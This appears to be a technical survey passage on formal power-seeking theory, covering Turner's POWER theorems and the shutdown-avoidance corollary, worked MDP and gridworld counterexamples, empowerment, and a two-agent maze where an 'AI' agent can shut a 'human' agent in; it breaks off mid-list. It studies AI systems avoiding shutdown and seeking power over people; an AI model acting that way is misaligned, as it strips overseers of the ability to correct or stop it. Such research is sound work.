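A common response to worries about AI systems is that people can turn off a system that misbehaves. In his dissertation, Turner replies that the vast majority of objective functions favor plans that avoid shutdown, and that an AI smarter than any human would anticipate attempts to switch it off and prepare for them. The theorem supports the first claim only for permutations or random draws of reward, and only in environments with the right structure. The second claim is an assumption about the AI's abilities.

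It also doesn't follow that the tasks people care about give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues address this separately with three examples: cleaning a room, making coffee and creating a vaccine. A deactivated agent can't get more reward for these tasks, so they suspect that seeking power is optimal for all of them. This argument is more relevant to ordinary goals than a count of permutations, but it doesn't need the corollary. It relies on shutdown giving no reward, so that avoiding shutdown is worthwhile whenever the agent could otherwise get some reward. It is close to Omohundro's point about the chess-playing machine.

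In May 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it describes training. Real policies aren't optimal, he wrote, and reward functions aren't goals; in training, they usually determine how an algorithm updates the network that chooses the actions. His objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it removes the most direct reason for using the corollary to predict how trained systems will behave.

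### A powerful state that most agents should leave

Self-loops add POWER, but an agent in a state with a self-loop and many exits should not necessarily stay there. Suppose Start has a self-loop and three arrows to terminal exits. The agent can stay and receive Start's reward forever, or leave and receive one exit's reward forever, so it does best by choosing the highest of the four rewards. With uniform IID reward, the highest of the four averages 4/5, so Start's POWER is 4/5 at every discount rate. Each exit has a POWER of 1/2.

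Start has the most POWER any state in a four-state environment can have, because the agent can reach every state from it in one step with certainty and every state has a self-loop. Turner and colleagues prove that a state has the maximum possible POWER exactly when both conditions hold.

Staying at Start therefore seeks POWER relative to leaving, but it is optimal only if Start has the largest of the four rewards, which is true for 1/4 of IID reward functions. For the other 3/4, leaving immediately is optimal. Adding exits raises Start's POWER but makes staying optimal for fewer reward functions. With ten exits, Start's POWER is 11/12, and staying is optimal for only 1/11 of reward functions.

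| State or action | POWER of the state it leads to | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at Start | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| Leave for any of the three exits | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The two measures give different results because Start's POWER includes the value of being able to leave. A policy gives one action for each state, so a policy that stays at Start on the first step never leaves. Even an agent that could change its action later wouldn't gain from waiting, because it already knows its reward function. If an exit is best, each step at Start only delays the better reward.

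Keeping options open would be more useful if the agent didn't yet know its goal. In the earlier version of their paper, Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a new task at regular intervals, with enough free time in between to go anywhere. Its best plan between tasks is to move to the state with the highest average optimal value over the tasks it might receive. In that situation, it makes sense to wait at Start.

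A forum user called ofer raised the problem of non-terminal self-loops while Turner was revising the paper. Ofer argued that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, seeking POWER always means choosing a reversible action over an irreversible one. If the only reversible action is a self-loop, seeking POWER means staying in the same state forever. But most reward functions may favor an irreversible move to one of many exits.

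Turner replied that Theorem 6.13 makes the right prediction in this case. The exits have more 1-cycles than Start, which has only one, so for most reward functions the optimal policy goes to an exit when γ is near 1. But he accepted that some of the paper's wording was poor. The version that ofer had read described actions that allow "strictly more control over the future" as always power-seeking and more likely to be optimal. In the published abstract, Turner and colleagues say instead that certain environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power.

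The objection refutes the idea that optimal agents generally move to the most powerful state they can reach. It leaves Theorem 6.13 intact, but it also shows how narrow the result about shutdown is. Suppose all three exits are forms of shutdown, such as powering down in three different rooms. Shutting down is then optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. This doesn't contradict Corollary 6.14, which concerns any one given terminal state, because each exit is optimal for only 1/4 of reward functions. If there are enough terminal states, agents may still tend to end up in one of them.

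### When seeking power is a detour

In ofer's example, the agent gives up its options by leaving a self-loop. POWER and optimality can also disagree when both of the agent's choices require it to move, as in the environment mentioned earlier, where the action leading to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives a more familiar example, which Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, suggested to Turner. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school, the student can still go to college. Suppose only the careers give rewards, and each reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

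With γ near 1, trade school has a POWER of about 3/4 because all three careers are still available, while college has a POWER of about 2/3 because it leads to only two. But for 2/3 of reward functions, the best career is one of those two, and going straight to college is the quickest way to reach it, so trade school is the better first move only if the third career is best.

Turner and colleagues explain the difference in terms of means and medians. POWER depends on the mean of the best attainable value, so a large gain for a minority of reward functions can outweigh small losses for the majority. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many reward functions favor it.

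For example, if γ = 0.99 and the best college career has a reward of 0.8, going to trade school first delays that career by one step and lowers the student's weighted average reward by about 0.008. When the third career is best, it beats the better college career by 1/4 on average, so going to trade school gains about 0.25. Twice as many reward functions lead to the loss as to the gain, so college is better for the median reward function. But the gain is roughly thirty times the loss, so trade school is better on average across reward functions.

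Under the average-reward criterion, this loss disappears because a one-step detour doesn't affect a long-run average. Going to trade school first is therefore average-optimal for every reward function, while going straight to college is average-optimal for only 2/3 of them. The small loss from the delay still determines which choice is optimal for any γ slightly below 1, and also when Turner and colleagues define optimality as the limit as γ approaches 1.

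In a comment on the post, Shah explained the same gap by dividing a state's POWER among its available options. Each option contributes the probability that it is optimal multiplied by its average reward when it is optimal, and this average can differ between options. For the original robot with γ near 1, staying in Hall averages 0.75 when it is optimal, while alternating between Hall and Lab averages about 0.58. Staying in Hall is optimal 1.33 times as often as alternating, but it contributes 1.71 times as much to Start's POWER.

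In the post, Turner gave up on proving that agents always seek out the most powerful states, because some of these states are too far out of the way. He still thought there was a good chance of proving that, from any starting state, agents tend to move towards states with more control over the future. In an appendix to the later paper, Turner and colleagues rule out the straightforward version of this claim. They prove that one action can lead to at least as much POWER as another for most reward distributions without being at least as likely to be optimal for most of them.

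A policy can also seek POWER in one state and give it up in the next. Turner and colleagues compare this to earning money in order to spend it. Similarly, a student who goes to college to keep two careers open eventually has to choose one and give up the other. We therefore have to judge whether a policy seeks POWER at a particular state and discount rate.

The paper does identify a type of fork at which, for average reward, the action leading to the larger set of RSDs tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal. The two actions' sets must have no RSDs in common, and the larger must contain a copy of the smaller. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The student's choice isn't one of them, because both schools lead to the college careers.

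## A better reward that is farther away

The detour through trade school reduces the student's discounted reward only slightly, because it takes one step and γ is close to 1. If the detour is longer or γ is lower, the delay can take away more reward than the extra options add.

Suppose an agent at Start can step directly into a near exit or enter a corridor of d states that ends in a choice among k far exits. Each far exit is then d steps farther away than the near one. Only the exits give reward, and each exit's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Call the near exit's reward N and the largest far reward M.

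An agent that takes the near exit gets N on every step from then on. An agent that goes far gets M on every step but starts d steps later, which multiplies the total by γ^d. Going far is therefore optimal when

γ^d × M > N

N is a uniform draw, so for a given M this has probability γ^d × M. M averages k/(k + 1), so over all reward functions

P(going far is optimal) = γ^d × k/(k + 1)

With d = 0, this is the result for the fork with equally distant exits. With d = 5, it gives these probabilities:

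| Far exits | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.9, going far is optimal for about 30% of reward functions when there is a single far exit, and for about 53% when there are nine. Extra exits make it more likely that at least one reward is large enough to justify the delay. But k/(k + 1) is always below 1, so the probability never reaches γ^d. With nine far exits and γ = 0.9, going far is optimal for most reward functions only if the exits are at most five steps farther away. An unlimited number of exits would raise that limit to six steps. With nine exits and γ = 0.99, the limit is 58 steps.

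These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If rewards were uniform between 0.9 and 1 instead, a far reward at d = 5 and γ = 0.9 would be worth at most 0.59 after discounting. The near reward would be at least 0.9, so the near exit would always be optimal. When the distances differ, the optimal choice depends on the ratio between rewards as well as their order.

### The same rewards at different discount rates

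Suppose the near exit gives 0.6 and the best far exit gives 0.9, again with d = 5. At γ = 0.9, the delay reduces the far reward's value to 0.53, so the agent takes the near exit. At γ = 0.99, the far reward is worth 0.86, so the agent takes the far exit. This second policy is non-myopic because it gives up a reward it could have soon for a larger one later. Only γ differs between the two cases, and the optimal choice changes at γ ≈ 0.92.

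Every reward function with M > N has exactly one such change, at γ = (N/M)^(1/d). With nine far exits, M > N for 90% of reward functions. For the other 10%, the near exit has the largest reward, so taking it is optimal at every γ.

In some environments, the optimal choice can't depend on γ. If the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, or stay where it is, it should always go straight to the best state and stay there. In his dissertation, Turner proves exactly which deterministic environments allow the optimal choice to change with γ. One sufficient condition is that the agent can't reach some state in one step, but can reach it in two steps if it starts with one move and not if it starts with another. In the example, the second state of the corridor meets this condition. Turner's criterion is so easy to meet that the vast majority of deterministic environments probably allow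 such changes.

The reward function also has to offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Turner lists several kinds of reward function that never offer this choice in a deterministic environment. If one state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent should take the shortest path to the rewarded state, whatever γ is. If several states with self-loops have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the agent should go to the nearest of them and stay there, again whatever γ is. An agent with a task that it either completes or doesn't may therefore take the same route at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

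Going far also doesn't show that an agent has a high discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that if a set of policies is optimal for some reward function at one discount rate, then for any other rate strictly between 0 and 1, we can construct a reward function that makes the same set optimal. In the example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.9, going far is optimal at γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.5, their construction gives the near exit a reward of 30, the best far exit 45, and the corridor states rewards that rise from about 42 to 44. A short-sighted agent then takes the long route because every step along it gives more reward than the near exit. We can therefore predict how γ will affect behaviour only after fixing a reward function or a distribution over reward functions.

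### When the corridor gives rewards too

As γ approaches 0, the formula for the empty corridor also approaches 0, so the near exit is almost always optimal. But with IID reward on every state, a myopic agent at a fork favours neither branch. The results differ because the empty corridor gives no reward, so each step along it is as bad as the worst possible exit.

Suppose each corridor state also has an independent uniform reward. Going far then gives a weighted average of the corridor's rewards and M, with a total weight of 1 − γ^d on the corridor and γ^d on M. The near reward is still a uniform draw, so the probability that it is smaller equals the mean of that weighted average:

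P(going far is optimal) = (1 − γ^d)/2 + γ^d × k/(k + 1)

For d = 5 and k = 9, the two versions compare as follows:

| Corridor | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Uniform IID reward | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, distance never makes the near exit the more likely choice. It only weakens the advantage of having more exits. With one exit on each side, each has probability 1/2 of being the optimal choice at every discount rate. A corridor without rewards is closer to many real tasks, in which an agent gets no reward until it finishes.

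Rewards along the way can also make the optimal choice change more than once as γ increases. Suppose the near exit gives 0.5, the first corridor state and the best far exit each give 0.6, and the other corridor states give 0. A very short-sighted agent, with γ below about 0.17, enters the corridor because 0.6 is more than 0.5. For γ between about 0.17 and 0.95, the near exit is optimal because the agent would lose too much reward in the states that give 0. Above about 0.95, entering the corridor is optimal again.

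As the discount rate rises from 0 towards 1, the optimal policy for any one reward function changes only finitely many times, a classical result that *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates. Turner proves that the order of two given options can reverse at most 2n − 1 times in an environment with n states. The example has 16 states, so the limit is 31, and only two changes occur.

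### Theorems for discount rates below 1

Turner's early theorems covered only agents that don't discount the future. In the blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, he called this assumption "pretty unrealistic" and distinguished three cases for IID reward:

- At γ = 0, no action in a deterministic environment is favoured over another.
- For γ between 0 and 1, optimal policies are more likely to go where the agent has strictly more options.
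- At γ = 1, they tend to keep a wide range of terminal states within reach, and the paths to those states no longer have to match.

The first case requires a deterministic environment because random transitions can make one action optimal for more reward functions than another, even for a myopic agent. Suppose one action leads to a single state and another leads to either of two states with equal probability. If each reward is the square of a uniform draw, the uncertain action is optimal for about 54% of reward functions. Its expected reward is the average of two draws, which for this distribution exceeds a single draw more than half the time.

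The middle case uses the same copying argument as the fork. Turner later removed the post's proof sketches for rewards that aren't IID, because he thought the actual theorems looked different.

The copying argument doesn't work for comparing the near exit with the far exits, because the paths to them differ in length. The larger set of far exits has a guaranteed advantage only for agents that maximise average reward. Turner and colleagues extend results of this kind below γ = 1 by using the fact that a state's POWER changes continuously with γ, even at γ = 1. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at discount rates close enough to 1.

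If the corridor is empty, d = 5 and k = 9, the first corridor state has a POWER of γ^4 × 9/10, while the near exit has 1/2. Going far therefore seeks POWER, relative to taking the near exit, when γ is above about 0.86, but it is optimal for most reward functions only when γ is above about 0.89. With a corridor of 50 states, going far seeks POWER only when γ is above about 0.988. Continuity guarantees that such a threshold exists, but finding it requires a calculation for each environment.

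### From average reward to discount rates near 1

The continuity of POWER doesn't determine which action is optimal. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to connect the probability of being optimal for average reward with that probability at γ near 1.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate from some threshold up to 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) describes Blackwell optimality as a bridge between discounted and average reward, because Blackwell-optimal policies are also average-optimal. But an average-optimal policy isn't always Blackwell-optimal. If the near exit and the best far exit both give 0.7, either choice gives the highest average reward, but with an empty corridor the near exit is strictly better at every γ below 1.

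Turner closed most of this gap in an appendix to his 2022 dissertation. The two criteria can differ on where an agent should end up only if two long-run outcomes tie for the highest average reward. When rewards come from a continuous distribution, such ties have zero probability, so each set of outcomes is exactly as likely to be Blackwell-optimal as to be average-optimal. Turner extended this result to every member of almost every orbit. Theorem 6.13, which shows that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes, therefore also holds for almost all orbits in the limit as γ approaches 1.

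"Almost all" leaves out some simple reward functions. Turner gives an example in which all the reward is on a single state. The opposite arrangement causes the same problem in the graph with nine far exits. Suppose every state has a reward of 1 except for one, which has 0. There are 16 ways to place the 0:

| State with reward 0 | Cases | Optimal for average reward | Optimal for γ strictly between 0 and 1 |
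|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor state | 5 | Tie | Near |
| The near exit | 1 | Far | Far |
| A far exit | 9 | Tie | Tie |
| Start | 1 | Tie | Tie |

Under average reward, going far is strictly better for one arrangement of the rewards and the near exit for none. Under discounted reward, the near exit is better for five arrangements and going far for one, however close γ is to 1. Tiny random changes to the rewards would break the ties, and the theorem would then apply. But if the best far exit gives 1.001, the first corridor state gives 0, and the near exit and the other corridor states give 1, going far is optimal only for γ above about 0.999.

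Turner and colleagues prove that the probability at a given γ differs from its limit as γ approaches 1 by at most the share of reward functions whose optimal policies still change between that γ and 1. In the empty corridor with d = 5 and k = 9, this share is about 4% at γ = 0.99 and 37% at γ = 0.9. The limiting probability of 0.90 is therefore a good guide at γ = 0.99 but a poor one at γ = 0.9.

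For a single reward function, the threshold (N/M)^(1/d) can be arbitrarily close to 1 if N and M are nearly equal, so any general bound must depend on the rewards. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends bounds of this kind from MDPs to two-player games.

None of these results guarantees that a larger but more distant set of exits is favoured at a fixed discount rate such as 0.9. The five-to-one majority for the near exit shows that such a guarantee would need further conditions on the rewards or the paths.

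## Maps of power in small gridworlds

In a gridworld, an agent moves one cell at a time around a grid, which may contain walls. Researchers can solve such environments exactly and colour each cell by its POWER to show where an agent would be best placed to pursue a goal picked at random.

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo mapped POWER in small gridworlds in *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems* (2022), the first of three blog posts. They did the work at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, and as far as they knew nobody had investigated POWER experimentally before. Their agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each cell's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. For each sampled reward function, they ran value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's estimated value from the values of its neighbours. They then averaged each state's optimal values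 over the samples.

They don't report how many reward functions they sampled, so the maps have no stated margin of error. But Gladstone AI released the code under the name POWERplay, with commands for reproducing every figure.

The smallest map is a 3×3 grid. An agent in the centre is at most two steps from any cell, while an agent in a corner is four steps from the opposite corner. As expected, POWER is higher in cells with more options nearby.

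### Nine cells by hand

We can check this pattern by hand with a simpler reward distribution. Suppose one cell, chosen uniformly at random, gives a reward of 1 and the other eight give 0. The optimal policy takes a shortest path to the rewarded cell and stays there. If that cell is d steps away, the discounted return is γ^d/(1 − γ), so the agent's expected return from a given starting cell is proportional to the average of γ^d over the nine cells.

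| Agent's position | Cells at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Average γ^d, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.980 |
| Edge | 1, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.983 |
| Centre | 1, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.987 |

POWER leaves out the current step, so the agent's own cell and the neighbouring cells count equally: the agent can be in any of them on the next step. The centre has five such cells and four more two steps away, so its POWER is (5 + 4γ)/9. POWER is (4 + 3γ + 2γ²)/9 for an edge cell and (3 + 3γ + 2γ² + γ³)/9 for a corner. At γ = 0.9, the values for the centre, edge and corner are 0.96, 0.92 and 0.89.

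Near γ = 0, POWER depends only on the number of cells within one step. Under Harris and Suo's uniform rewards, a myopic agent gets the best of five draws in the centre, four at an edge and three in a corner, so POWER is 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4 respectively. Near γ = 1, the agent gets the best of nine draws wherever it starts, and all nine cells have a POWER of 9/10.

### From junctions to the middle of the maze

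Harris and Suo's second environment is a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, intermediate in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and cells of the same type have roughly equal values. The number of cells the agent can be in on the next step explains these differences, since it is two at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of two, three or four draws averages 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, respectively.

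This count is the same for two junctions that differ only in their position in the maze. Harris compares a junction at least 10 steps from the bottom-right cell with a more central one at most 7 steps from any cell. At γ = 0.01 they have about the same POWER. At γ = 0.99 the highest values are around a few cells near the middle of the maze, and the outlying junctions have lower values. He and Suo swept γ from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that the pattern moved inwards as γ increased. They found the same contrast between short-sighted and far-sighted agents in an irregular 20×20 grid with 220 open cells, which they call the "robot face".

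A row of seven cells is enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose again that one random cell has a reward of 1:

| Cell | POWER, γ = 0.01 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Either end | 0.287 | 0.979 |
| Second from either end | 0.430 | 0.986 |
| Third from either end | 0.431 | 0.990 |
| Middle | 0.431 | 0.991 |

The five inner cells are almost interchangeable for a short-sighted agent, since each has a neighbour on both sides. A cell's value to a far-sighted agent depends on the average distance to a possible goal, which is shortest from the middle cell.

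The maps' colours exaggerate this concentration. Harris explains in a footnote that the colours are scaled to the highest and lowest values in each frame of the animation, so a frame uses the full range even when its values are nearly equal. In the row of seven, the gap between the middle and the ends shrinks from 0.144 at γ = 0.01 to 0.013 at γ = 0.99. The far-sighted agent has a clearer favourite position, but it loses much less by being elsewhere.

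According to another footnote, absolute POWER always rises with the planning horizon. That is true in these grids because the agent can stay in any cell, but it isn't true in general. In the four-state robot example, Hall's POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.58 as γ rises, because the robot can't stay in Lab.

### Moves that the agent can undo

The gaps in these grids shrink for the same reason as the gap between Hall and Lab: an agent in a bad position can walk to a better one. Suppose two cells s and s′ are neighbours and the agent can step either way between them. From s, one available plan is to step to s′ and then do whatever would have been best from there. This plan spends one step in s′, which has a weight of 1 − γ in the POWER formula. The remaining weight, γ, goes to the same future that an agent starting in s′ would have had. So

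POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) × (average reward of s′) + γ × POWER(s′)

POWER(s) is therefore lower than POWER(s′) by at most 1 − γ times the difference between POWER(s′) and the average reward of s′, and that difference can't exceed the range of the rewards. The same argument holds with s and s′ swapped, which gives the bound mentioned earlier for states that can reach each other in one step (Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues).

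In the 3×3 grid with one rewarded cell, a corner cell and an edge cell differ in power by exactly (1 − γ³)/9. At γ = 0.9 that is 0.03, below the bound of 0.1. For cells farther apart, the bounds for each step along the path add up. Two cells ten steps apart in Harris and Suo's maze can differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

In the limit γ = 1, a state's POWER depends only on where the agent can settle for good from that state. Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 6.12 that if the long-run outcomes available from s contain a copy of all the non-dominated ones available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions. In a grid where every move is reversible, the agent can settle in any cell from any other, so all cells, including dead ends, have the same long-run outcomes and the same POWER.

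### A one-way door

A wall now separates the right-hand column of the 3×3 grid from the other two. Its only opening is a one-way door from the centre to the right edge cell. An agent on the left can still reach all nine cells, while an agent on the right can reach only three.

The centre cell's POWER has not changed, because its shortest paths to all nine cells are as long as before. From the right edge cell, the agent can no longer reach six of the nine possible goals. It can be in any of the remaining three cells on the next step, so with one rewarded cell the right edge cell's POWER is 3/9 at every discount rate.

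| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Right edge, open grid | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Right edge, behind the door | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| Gap with the door | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.662 | 2/3 |

The gap in power between these two neighbouring cells closes as γ rises if there is no door, but widens if there is one, because a patient agent on the left can use every distant cell while one on the right has nowhere else to go. Proposition 5.5 doesn't apply to the pair once the door is added, since the agent can't step back. Under uniform IID rewards the difference is smaller, at 9/10 against 3/4, but it also persists as γ rises.

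The corners on the left also lose a little power. At γ = 0.9, the top-left corner's power drops from 0.89 to 0.88 because the agent now has to go through the centre to reach the top-right corner. This only delays the agent, so the loss disappears as γ approaches 1.

With uniform rewards and γ near 1, an agent in the centre should go through the door only if the best of the nine cells is behind it, which is true for 1/3 of reward functions. Going through loses POWER, and most optimal policies avoid it. If the door is reversed, most optimal policies make the move that loses POWER. An agent that starts in the three-cell column still loses POWER by going through, from 9/10 to 6/7, because it can't return to those three cells. But six of the nine cells are on the other side, so going through is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions, just as leaving Start was optimal for most of them in the example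 with three exits.

### Empowerment on the same grid

Empowerment gives a similar map without any reward functions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later states, or roughly how many bits the agent could transmit to those states through its choice of actions. In the grid, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells within n steps. The stay action removes the earlier problem with odd and even values of n.

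| Position | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| Edge | 2.00 | 2.81 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Centre | 2.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Right edge, behind the door | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Lengthening the horizon, like raising γ, shrinks the differences within the open grid and increases the difference made by the door. At n = 4, empowerment is equal across the open grid, but POWER is still slightly higher at the centre for any γ below 1.

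*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) connects the two approaches. Its measure raises a person's ability to attain each possible goal to a power ζ, adds the results across goals and takes a base-2 logarithm, giving a value in bits. For ζ above 1, this value is an upper bound on a version of empowerment, and the two are equal in some edge cases. The 3×3 grid shows why one would expect this. If each goal is to be in a particular cell after n steps, the agent can attain it either with certainty or not at all, so adding up its abilities counts the reachable cells.

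More recent work replaces the fixed n with discounting, which brings empowerment closer to POWER. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), an agent has a set of skills, each of which is a policy. The "potential empowerment" of a state is the most information that the choice of skill can carry about a future state, with later times given less weight. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) maps this quantity in gridworlds. It is highest in the centre of an open grid, and high at the gaps that connect regions in an 8×8 grid with walls.

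Another experiment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* adds a key to a 5×5 grid with walls. A policy that moves towards higher empowerment fetches the key before going to the central cell, so the best state is being in the centre with the key. By contrast, as γ approaches 1, an agent that can still fetch the key has at least as much POWER as one that already has it, because it can reach every outcome the other can. Already having the key saves time, but a gap in POWER would remain in the limit only if an agent permanently lost access to the key.

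How far such an advantage spreads depends on the length of the agent's plans. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) maps the gain in empowerment around a door. The gain stays within a short range of the door when the agent's actions are single moves, but extends across the entire grid when the model uses whole plans for reaching goals. The same happens to POWER in Harris and Suo's maze when γ increases.

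All of these maps require a model of the environment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead estimates empowerment from the transitions an agent makes, and compares the estimates with exact values for each cell of a gridworld. Describing the observations in ordinary language made the estimates worse in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle but had comparatively little effect in the gridworld. A language model that was given the full definition of empowerment and scored the states directly overestimated the values by a factor of 10 to 25.

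### A second agent in the maze

Harris saw the concentration of POWER as at least a hint of competition, since several far-sighted agents might want the same few central cells. In the third post of the series, *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), he and Suo put two agents in the 31-cell maze. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI. H first learns its optimal policies while A moves at random, and A then learns the best response to each of those policies. The two agents' reward functions are statistically independent.

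At a discount factor of γ = 0.1, agent H has a POWER of 0.680 in one cell when agent A is in a corridor. If A is at a junction instead, H's POWER in the same cell drops to 0.653. Over all 961 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.54, so one agent tends to have less POWER in states where the other has more.

The effect comes from the way the rewards work. A doesn't take options away from H, since in this version the agents can walk through each other and H can make all the same moves as before. But each combination of positions has its own reward, so H has preferences about where A stands. Because their goals are unrelated, A's next move is effectively random to H, and the reward H can expect from a move is an average over the cells A might enter. Averages over more cells are less extreme, so H gains less by choosing well. For a fully myopic H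 with four cells to choose from, the best average is about 0.67 if A has three possible next cells and 0.65 if it has four, which is close to the drop Harris and Suo measured.

They then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell. Under this rule, one agent's options do shrink as the other's grow. At γ = 0.99, A has the most POWER when H is in a dead-end corridor and A is close enough to the entrance to shut H in. H's POWER is low in the same states. The rule moves the correlation from about −0.32 to −0.45. Harris and Suo were surprised that signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

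A reader of the first post had asked about a related case. A man buying a used car publicly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, although he and the seller would both have accepted any price up to $10,000. He now has fewer options but a stronger bargaining position. Harris replied that the corridor involves the same kind of trade-off, since A has to give up its own freedom to move and stand at the entrance to confine H. In the maze, A prefers keeping its own options to blocking H, but it still values being able to block H.

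### Babies, adults and paperclip maximisers

The same reader raised two objections to measuring power by options at all. The first is that every decision in a finite life closes off some futures, so by this measure a baby should have more power than an adult. Harris accepted the reasoning and suggested testing it by sending the agent to an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns.

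A simple version of that test can be done by hand. Suppose an agent lives for 80 one-year steps and then enters a terminal death state. It has no choices for the first 20 years. After that, it chooses each year among nine new states, and its choice doesn't affect which nine are available the next year. With uniform IID rewards, the average reward is 0.5 for a year without choices, 0.9 for a year with choices, and 0.5 for every step after death.

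| Age | Years with choices still ahead | POWER, γ = 0.95 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, starting in 20 years | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 60, starting now | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 30, starting now | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The baby never has more POWER than the 20-year-old, who has the same choices ahead without the wait. It has more than the 50-year-old at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95. So the objection holds for a plain count of futures but only sometimes for POWER, which gives less weight to options the agent can't use yet. As γ approaches 1, the time spent dead outweighs everything else, and POWER approaches 0.5 for all three.

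The reader also asked why one should average over all possible reward functions. A paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, might be hopeless at every other goal, yet most people would still call it powerful. Harris answered that such a machine would probably first acquire resources that help with almost any goal, which would raise its POWER, and then use them to make paperclips, with its POWER eventually falling to zero. He proposed checking this by plotting POWER along an agent's path.

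With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER wouldn't reach zero, because even a terminal state has a POWER of 0.5 under the uniform distribution. In the open 3×3 grid, the rise and fall is partly a coincidence of the grid's shape. If the only reward is in the corner opposite the agent, there are six shortest routes to it. Four pass through the centre, and at γ = 0.9 POWER along them rises from 0.89 to 0.96 and falls back to 0.89. The other two follow the edges of the grid, where POWER never exceeds 0.92. All six routes are optimal, so an agent that goes through the centre doesn't do so because the centre has more POWER.

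Another way to handle the paperclip case is to average only over the goals an agent might really have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the first step of Turner and colleagues' measure this way, as the expected value of the optimal policy given the agent's credences about its reward function. If the agent is certain of its goal, the average has only one term, so a machine that is very good at making paperclips and certain that it wants them counts as powerful. The drawback is that power no longer means general ability, and two agents in the same state can have different amounts of it.

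Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he sees a similar limit on what instrumental convergence can predict, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. The ranking in the 3×3 grid stays the same even with a fair amount of such information. Suppose the single reward is more likely to be in the top-left corner than anywhere else, and equally likely to be in each of the other eight cells. At γ = 0.9, the centre has more POWER than that corner until the corner's probability reaches about 45%.

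## Telling optimal policies from random ones in ten-state environments

The examples so far start from a set of reward functions and show which actions are optimal. One can also start from a policy and ask whether it looks optimised for anything. If optimal policies keep options open and lead to distant rewards, they should look different from random policies, even to someone who doesn't know the rewards.

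In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) tested this on ten thousand small random MDPs. They wanted a measurable definition of coherence, a word that AI safety researchers use loosely for behaviour that consistently serves some goal. Researchers disagree about whether any sufficiently capable AI system would be coherent, and the two sides often mean different things by the word.

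### Coherence as a ratio of two probabilities

Being optimal for some reward function can't be the definition, because every policy meets it. Give a reward of 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to all the others, and the policy is optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore compare two ways of producing a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action at random in each state.
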